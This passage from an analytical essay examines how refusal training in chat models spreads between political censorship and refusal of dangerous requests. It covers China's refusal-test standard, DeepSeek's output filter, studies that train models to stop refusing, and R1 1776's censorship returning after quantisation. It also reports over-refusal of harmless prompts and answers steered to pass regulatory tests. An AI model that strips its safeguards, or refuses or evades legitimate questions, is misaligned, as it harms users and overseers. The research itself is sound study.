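| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, violence |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, gender, age |
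| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright, trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | harm to health, defamation, privacy |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | inaccurate or unreliable content |

Subversion and the promotion of violence thus belong to the same group. Instructions for making a weapon have no entry of their own, but could fall under terrorism, violence, content prohibited by other laws, or harm to someone's health, depending on the request.

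Companies must build one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. It must cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 20 questions on each. An assessor draws at least 300 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse at most 5% of a sample from that bank.

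The refusal test pools all its subjects, with no separate threshold for politics or violence. In a bank of the minimum size, subversion, national security and separatism could account for 60 of the 500 questions. A model that answered all 60 and refused everything else would score

$$\frac{440}{500} = 88\%,$$

and fail. Violence, obscenity and pornography together form one risk, which could account for only 20 questions. A model could answer all of those and still pass with 96%. The minimum test therefore puts more pressure on a company to train political refusals than to train refusals of violent requests, although a company can include more questions about violence.

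"What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" doesn't clearly belong in either the bank of questions a model should refuse or the bank it should answer. Under the national standard, models should refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others, so a neutral question about history would seem to need an answer. But a third test requires at least 90% of sampled replies to be free of all 31 risks, including harm to the national image. An accurate answer could fail that test, while a refusal could count against the model if the question is in the bank it should answer. An answer steered to avoid the listed risks would satisfy both tests. Chinese developers therefore have a reason to prefer steered answers, regardless of how refusal works inside the model.

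The rules don't require companies to train on all the risks together, so a developer could use separate data and rewards for politics and violence and still pass the same tests. The standard does require separate labelling rules for safety data and for data that teaches ordinary skills, and political and dangerous content both count as safety data. The 2024 document required companies to have labelling rules for all 31 risks, but the 2025 standard makes this an optional item in the assessment.

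How strictly the rules bind companies is also uncertain. A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* lists it as a recommended standard, and the introduction to the English translation questions whether the authorities can enforce its stricter parts. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and 01.AI helped draft the standard, but 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B, an older model, refused almost none of Frank's political questions. So a Chinese company's model doesn't necessarily refuse political questions just because the rules for public services cover them.

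### Filters outside the model

A company can also block a reply after the model has written it, without changing the model. DeepSeek-AI describes such a filter in its official R1 service. Software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety standards to DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether the service should withdraw the reply.

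Here too, one list of 11 standards covers both subjects. One standard forbids advice on making weapons or drugs, another forbids teaching people to bypass network restrictions, and a third requires replies to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The third is broad enough to cover politically sensitive history, though the list names no historical events.

The same classifier can serve as both a reward and a filter. Alibaba offers a version of Qwen3Guard that checks a reply token by token while another model writes it, so that the surrounding software can interrupt. Using the classifier as a reward changes the chat model's weights, so the refusals remain when someone downloads the model, whereas refusals that come from a filter disappear when someone runs the model without it. Someone testing the model through a company's app can't easily tell which of the two caused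 a refusal.

Chinese companies can't rely on filters alone, because the national standard applies its 90% threshold to "original content that is directly output by the model", before any other processing. The 2024 document defines model output the same way. These rules give companies a reason to train political restrictions into the weights.

For other risks, DeepSeek relies heavily on the filter. On its 1,120 in-house safety questions, on subjects such as crime, self-harm and discrimination, R1 gave unsafe replies to 25.2% without the filter and 8.5% with it. The filter also raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%, so most of the refusals that a user of DeepSeek's service would see on such questions come from the filter.

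## How refusal training on one topic spreads to others

Training a language model to refuse questions about one subject may also change its replies on other subjects. Training adjusts the model's weights, many of which contribute to replies on every subject. The more similarly the model represents two subjects, the more training it to refuse questions about one should affect its replies on the other.

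### One step of training

Imagine a model that decides whether to refuse by adding up weights. The weight $w_s$ counts for any contentious prompt, political or dangerous. The weight $w_p$ counts only for political questions, and $w_h$ only for dangerous requests. The total is a score $z$, which sets the probability $p$ of a refusal:

$$z_{\text{political}} = w_s + w_p, \qquad z_{\text{dangerous}} = w_s + w_h, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

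All the weights start at 0, so the model refuses half of all prompts. The developer then trains it for a single step to refuse one political question. Gradient descent, the usual training method, raises each weight used for that question by $\eta(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the increase is 0.5, so $w_s$ and $w_p$ rise to 0.5 while $w_h$ stays at 0.

| Prompt | Score before | Score after | Chance of refusal before | Chance of refusal after |
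|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political question | 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 73% |
| Dangerous request | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 62% |
| Cake recipe | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The model now refuses more dangerous requests, although the training example had nothing to do with danger. In general, if $x$ lists the features of the training prompt and $x'$ those of another prompt, the other prompt's score changes by

$$\Delta z(x') = \eta(1-p)\; x \cdot x'.$$

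The dot product measures how much the two prompts have in common. In a real model, a training step changes weights in many layers, so the relevant dot product is between the two prompts' gradients, which list how strongly each weight affects the score. The formula is then only an approximation that holds for small steps.

A change can spread without showing up clearly in refusal rates. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer political questions, which lowers $w_s$ by 0.5. A dangerous request that scored 4 now scores 3.5, and its chance of refusal falls only from 98.2% to 97.1%. A test with 100 blatantly dangerous requests would probably miss the change, but a test with borderline requests, which score near 0, would reveal it.

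Frank measured nearly perpendicular directions for political and dangerous prompts, which suggests that the model detects them in largely different ways. Refusal training on one topic should therefore have little effect on how the model detects the other, but it could still affect refusals on both through a shared final stage.

### From one kind of harm to another

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of spread between categories of harm in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They trained two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, to stop refusing prompts in a single domain. For cybersecurity, they used 620 prompts that Mistral had refused and 700 that Qwen had refused. For general safety, they started from 637 prompts. They then tested the models in seven domains. The refusal rates for five of these are shown below, in percent.

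| Domain tested | Mistral, original | Mistral, after cybersecurity training | Mistral, after safety training | Qwen, original | Qwen, after cybersecurity training | Qwen, after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| General safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
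| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |

The cybersecurity training mostly affected cybersecurity refusals, though it also lowered Mistral's general safety refusals by 30 points. The effects of the safety training spread much further. It reduced cybersecurity refusals almost as much as the cybersecurity training did, and left them lower than the safety refusals it targeted.

The breadth of the safety category may explain the difference. Mushtaq and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort prompts from several public collections of harmful requests, and the safety category probably covers much of what models treat as dangerous. In Qwen, the safety training also cut refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 51.5% to 10.5%, which suggests it weakened refusal in general. But Qwen's two runs are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed all of its weights in the safety run and only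 a small set of added weights in the cybersecurity run.

Representations in the original Mistral model gave some indication of where the change would spread. At an early layer, the direction for cybersecurity most resembled prompts about safety, while the direction for safety resembled prompts from every other domain. This fits the gradient example, but the match could be a coincidence because it covers only two trained domains and one layer.

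Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the safety training with refusals from the other domains mixed in. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals returned to 69.5%, slightly above their original rate, but its bias refusals recovered only to 56.5%. Qwen's cybersecurity refusals recovered to 55% and its bias refusals to 70%. Safety refusals stayed low, at 41% in Mistral and 16% in Qwen. In the gradient example, the added refusals would raise the shared weight again and leave the topic's own weight low. A model can therefore learn to treat two domains differently even if its refusals in them initially fall together, provided the training data cover both.

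None of the seven domains was explicitly political, so these figures can't tell us how much refusal training would spread between dangerous requests and political questions. But the spread does depend on the rest of the training data. A company that trains a model to answer political questions might weaken its refusals of dangerous requests if it uses political examples alone, but not if it also includes dangerous requests paired with refusals.

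Refusal training can also spread less than a developer wants. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) argues that training on stock apologies teaches a model superficial shortcuts. The model then refuses the kinds of harmful request it saw in training but can fail to refuse unfamiliar attacks. Refusal spreads to prompts that the model represents similarly, whether or not people see them as similar in meaning. Relying on wording can also make a model refuse a harmless question about a massacre.

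### Refusals given for different reasons

A single training run can produce refusals that a developer can adjust separately by category. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on about 10,000 refusals in five categories: unsafe requests, incomplete requests, questions without a definite answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. They placed a category marker at the start of each refusal, and the model learned to write the marker before refusing. They could then change the refusal rate for one category without retraining by controlling when the model could write that category's marker.

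A developer could give political refusals their own marker in the same way. However, ordinary models don't write such markers, and their political and harm refusals often open with the same apology. The method also acts at the first word of the reply, so it doesn't show that the model detects the five categories separately.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They trained three chat models, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, on two kinds of refusal, one where the model doesn't know the answer and one where the request is unsafe.

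Models that learned safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second refused unsafe requests at high rates, but their general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially. Models trained in the opposite order learned both kinds of refusal and largely kept their other abilities. Two developers who train on identical data in different orders could therefore see different amounts of spread.

Son and colleagues compared the two kinds of refusal inside the models using 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contained one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable version of each. The directions for the two kinds had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, far above the values near 0 that Frank found for politics and danger in most models. One likely reason is that Son and colleagues' models refused every prompt on one side of the comparison and answered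 every prompt on the other, whereas Frank's models answered most of the political questions.

A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. If political refusals behave like knowledge refusals, training a model to refuse dangerous requests might affect how it handles political ones more than the reverse.

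That assumption is quite uncertain, because the prompts themselves may have created some of the overlap. Some ask how to find a phone number, with a fictional person in the knowledge version and a real, sensitive target in the safety version. A model might refuse both for privacy reasons. The cosines were also already high in the original chat models, and Son and colleagues' extra training lowered them slightly, for example from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama. The common direction therefore did not come from their training.

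### Thirty examples about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues tested how easily a model picks up political censorship from training examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples of reasoning mixed with between 0 and 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. With 30 censored replies, or about 3% of the data, the model gave censored replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on three tests of maths and science did not consistently decline, so a developer who checked only those tests would not notice the change.

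The censorship also spread to other political subjects. On 200 questions from ten other sensitive categories, the model censored more as the number of Taiwan examples increased, though less than it did on Taiwan. The researchers did not test whether it also refused dangerous requests more often.

The model still answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics, but more often left its reasoning blank, as R1 does when it censors. The form of the training examples had therefore spread to science questions without the refusal. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that blank reasoning seldom causes a refusal by itself. When they forced a 70-billion-parameter derivative of R1 to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. It did become more likely to begin with "Sorry", so blank reasoning seems to raise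 the chance of a refusal.

The wording of the training examples made a large difference. After training on ten of R1's steered answers about Taiwan, the Qwen model censored 82% of the test questions. When Naseh and colleagues replaced the ten answers with one fixed apology, the figure rose to 98.5%. A fixed sentence is easier to learn than varied propaganda. If a developer has already trained a model to give the same apology to dangerous requests, political training might strengthen that existing reply.

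Frank's readers classed most of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers on sensitive subjects as propaganda, so the 30 examples may have strengthened a tendency that Alibaba had already trained into the model. Repeating the experiment on a model without such training would show how much censorship 30 examples can produce on their own.

### What passes from R1 to its derivatives

Because this transfer happens so easily, it is more likely that the examples DeepSeek used to train R1's smaller derivatives contained little censorship. If censored replies had made up even 3% of those examples, the derivatives should have censored far more than the 0.3% or less that Naseh and colleagues found. The few cases they found, mostly about Tiananmen, could come from stray censored examples, as they suggest, or from the models DeepSeek started with.

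Training one model on another's replies in this way is called distillation. It copies behaviour that appears in the examples, so a model trained only on R1's mathematical replies can learn its mathematics without learning its political behaviour. Neither R1's internal refusal directions nor its weights pass to the smaller model directly.

The smaller model's earlier training also affects how well it refuses. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested the derivatives on Chinese questions covering 31 categories of risk. The 32-billion-parameter derivative of Qwen was generally the best at refusing risky questions, and the 70-billion-parameter derivative of Llama was the worst. DeepSeek had trained both on the same examples, so the difference probably comes from what each model had learned before that.

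Censorship also carries over between languages, though not completely. When Naseh and colleagues translated the prompts that R1 censored in English, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed which languages it used to train R1 to give these replies. If it used mostly Chinese and English, most of the censorship spread to Farsi without direct training.

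### R1 1776: training a model to answer again

In early 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, retrained the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to answer the political questions that R1 censored, and named the result R1 1776. If refusals of political questions and refusals of dangerous requests relied on the same weights, this retraining should also have weakened the latter.

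According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and built a multilingual classifier to detect them. It used the classifier to collect 40,000 user prompts and gathered factual answers for retraining the model. Perplexity's public description of the retrained model, *R1 1776*, reports a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. People and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity also found that the retrained model matched the original in maths and reasoning. The description reports no test of dangerous requests.

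Naseh and colleagues confirmed the main claim, finding that R1 1776 censored its answers to none of their 10,030 prompts. But on a sample of 600 prompts, two judge models more often rated R1 1776's answers as less factually accurate than answers the researchers had obtained from the original R1 without retraining it. One of R1 1776's answers wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. So retraining a model to answer doesn't ensure that its answers are accurate.

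The original R1 often complies with dangerous requests, so a drop in harm refusals after political retraining would be harder to detect in it than in a model that refuses nearly all such requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 gave harmful replies to 58.8% of the misinformation requests in the HarmBench test set. R1 also comes close to combining heavy political censorship with weak harm refusal, a pattern missing from the comparisons of other models. It is an imperfect example because most of its censorship consists of steered answers rather than refusals.

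Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft tested R1 and two retrained versions of it, Perplexity's R1 1776 and their own MAI-DS-R1, on 320 HarmBench requests. They report that MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content at most half as often as either of the other two. They draw no conclusion about whether Perplexity's retraining made R1 less safe.

Hassan and colleagues trained Microsoft's model on roughly 350,000 examples about blocked topics and 110,000 examples of safety and other refusals. It answered 99.3% of 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages, compared with 99.1% for R1 1776 and about 45% for R1, a figure based on Microsoft's stated ratio. The same training run made the model much more willing to discuss censored subjects and less willing to give harmful replies. Microsoft's public description of the model, *MAI-DS-R1*, likewise presents it as open on blocked topics but restrictive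 on instructions for violence.

A model with one refusal score for every subject and no topic-specific weights could not learn to refuse more harmful requests and fewer political questions. The result is good evidence that training can separate the two behaviours, but weaker evidence that they were already separate in R1. The 110,000 safety examples could have rebuilt harm refusals that the political examples had weakened. The HarmBench figures also include copyright violations, so some of the improvement may have little to do with dangerous requests.

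### Censorship that came back

Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at 16 bits and 8 bits per weight. A program repeatedly prompted the model to list subjects it might avoid, then checked each one with separate requests. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including historical events and Taiwan, while the 16-bit version refused none. When asked about Tiananmen, the 8-bit version left its reasoning blank and gave R1's stock apology.

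A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had tested the more precise version but given users the 8-bit one. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's service and found no censorship, possibly because they ran their test after the fix.

Rounding a model's weights can't teach it Chinese government positions, so the censored replies must have survived Perplexity's retraining in some form. The retraining may have lowered the score for political refusal to just below the threshold for refusing, so that rounding errors could push it back over. The model chooses between blank and written reasoning at the start of its reply, where a small change can alter the rest. Rager and colleagues didn't trace the cause, and 8-bit storage usually changes a model's behaviour very little, so other researchers should repeat the test.

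The 8-bit version also refused most kinds of dangerous or illegal requests, including those about weapons, fraud and violence. It answered requests about drugs, academic cheating, workplace problems and environmental destruction, which the 70-billion-parameter R1 derivative refused. Perplexity's retraining may have spread to these milder subjects, but the program can miss refusals. Because the political refusals had also returned in this version, the result can't show whether harm refusals survive when political ones are gone. The same check on the 16-bit version would be more useful.

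Numerical precision might also explain why two studies of the 70-billion-parameter R1 derivative disagree. Rager and colleagues found that it refused a wide range of Chinese political topics, whereas Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of its replies. Rager and colleagues' published list of refused topics comes from an 8-bit version. The studies also used different prompts, which could account for part of the gap. Only a test of both versions on the same questions would settle it.

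### The experiment that would separate them

To test directly whether refusal training spreads between dangerous requests and politically sensitive history, researchers could train several copies of one base model that has had no other post-training. Every copy would receive the same ordinary examples of helpful answers, and only the refusals added to those examples would differ.

| Copy | Added refusals |
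|---|---|
| Control | none |
| Harm only | 1,000 dangerous requests |
| Political only | 1,000 questions about sensitive history |
| Both | all 2,000 of these |
| Unrelated | 1,000 questions about gardening |

Researchers would then test every copy on new dangerous requests and new historical questions. With $r_P$ for the refusal rate on political questions and $r_H$ for the rate on dangerous requests, the spread in each direction is

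$$S_{H \to P} = r_P(\text{harm only}) - r_P(\text{control}), \qquad S_{P \to H} = r_H(\text{political only}) - r_H(\text{control}).$$

Comparing the harm-only copy with the gardening copy shows how much of this spread is specific to danger and politics. Suppose the control refuses 2% of political questions, the harm-only copy 20% and the gardening copy 18%. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would have raised political refusals by 18 percentage points, but training it to refuse gardening questions would have raised them by 16. Almost all of the spread would then come from a general tendency to refuse, not from a resemblance between politics and danger.

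The choice of political subject matters because base models have already learned associations from their training text, which includes other chatbots' refusals. Researchers could train another copy to refuse questions about an uncontroversial subject, such as nineteenth-century Belgian history, to test whether the sensitivity of Tiananmen affects the spread. They should also repeat the training with different apologies for the two subjects. If refusals no longer spread when the apologies differed, the shared wording was probably the cause.

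The copy trained on both subjects would show whether mixed data create a connection between the two kinds of refusal that neither kind of data creates alone. Researchers could disable its harm refusals and count its political refusals, then do the reverse, which would supply the double dissociation missing from existing models. They should also train versions on one subject and then the other, in both orders, because order mattered so much in Son and colleagues' experiment. All the copies would start from the same weights, so their internal directions would be easier to compare than those of models from different companies.

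The tests would need enough prompts to detect a moderate effect. With 200 prompts per subject and refusal rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of almost 10 percentage points between two copies. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary between runs.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Son and colleagues trained models on two kinds of refusal, but neither was political and the models had already gone through post-training. Mushtaq and colleagues measured spread between domains of harm, while Naseh and colleagues trained a model to censor politics. That last experiment needed little more than 1,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter model, so cost is not a serious obstacle. Just running a standard set of dangerous requests through Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan models would give a first estimate of how far political training spreads to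 harm refusal.
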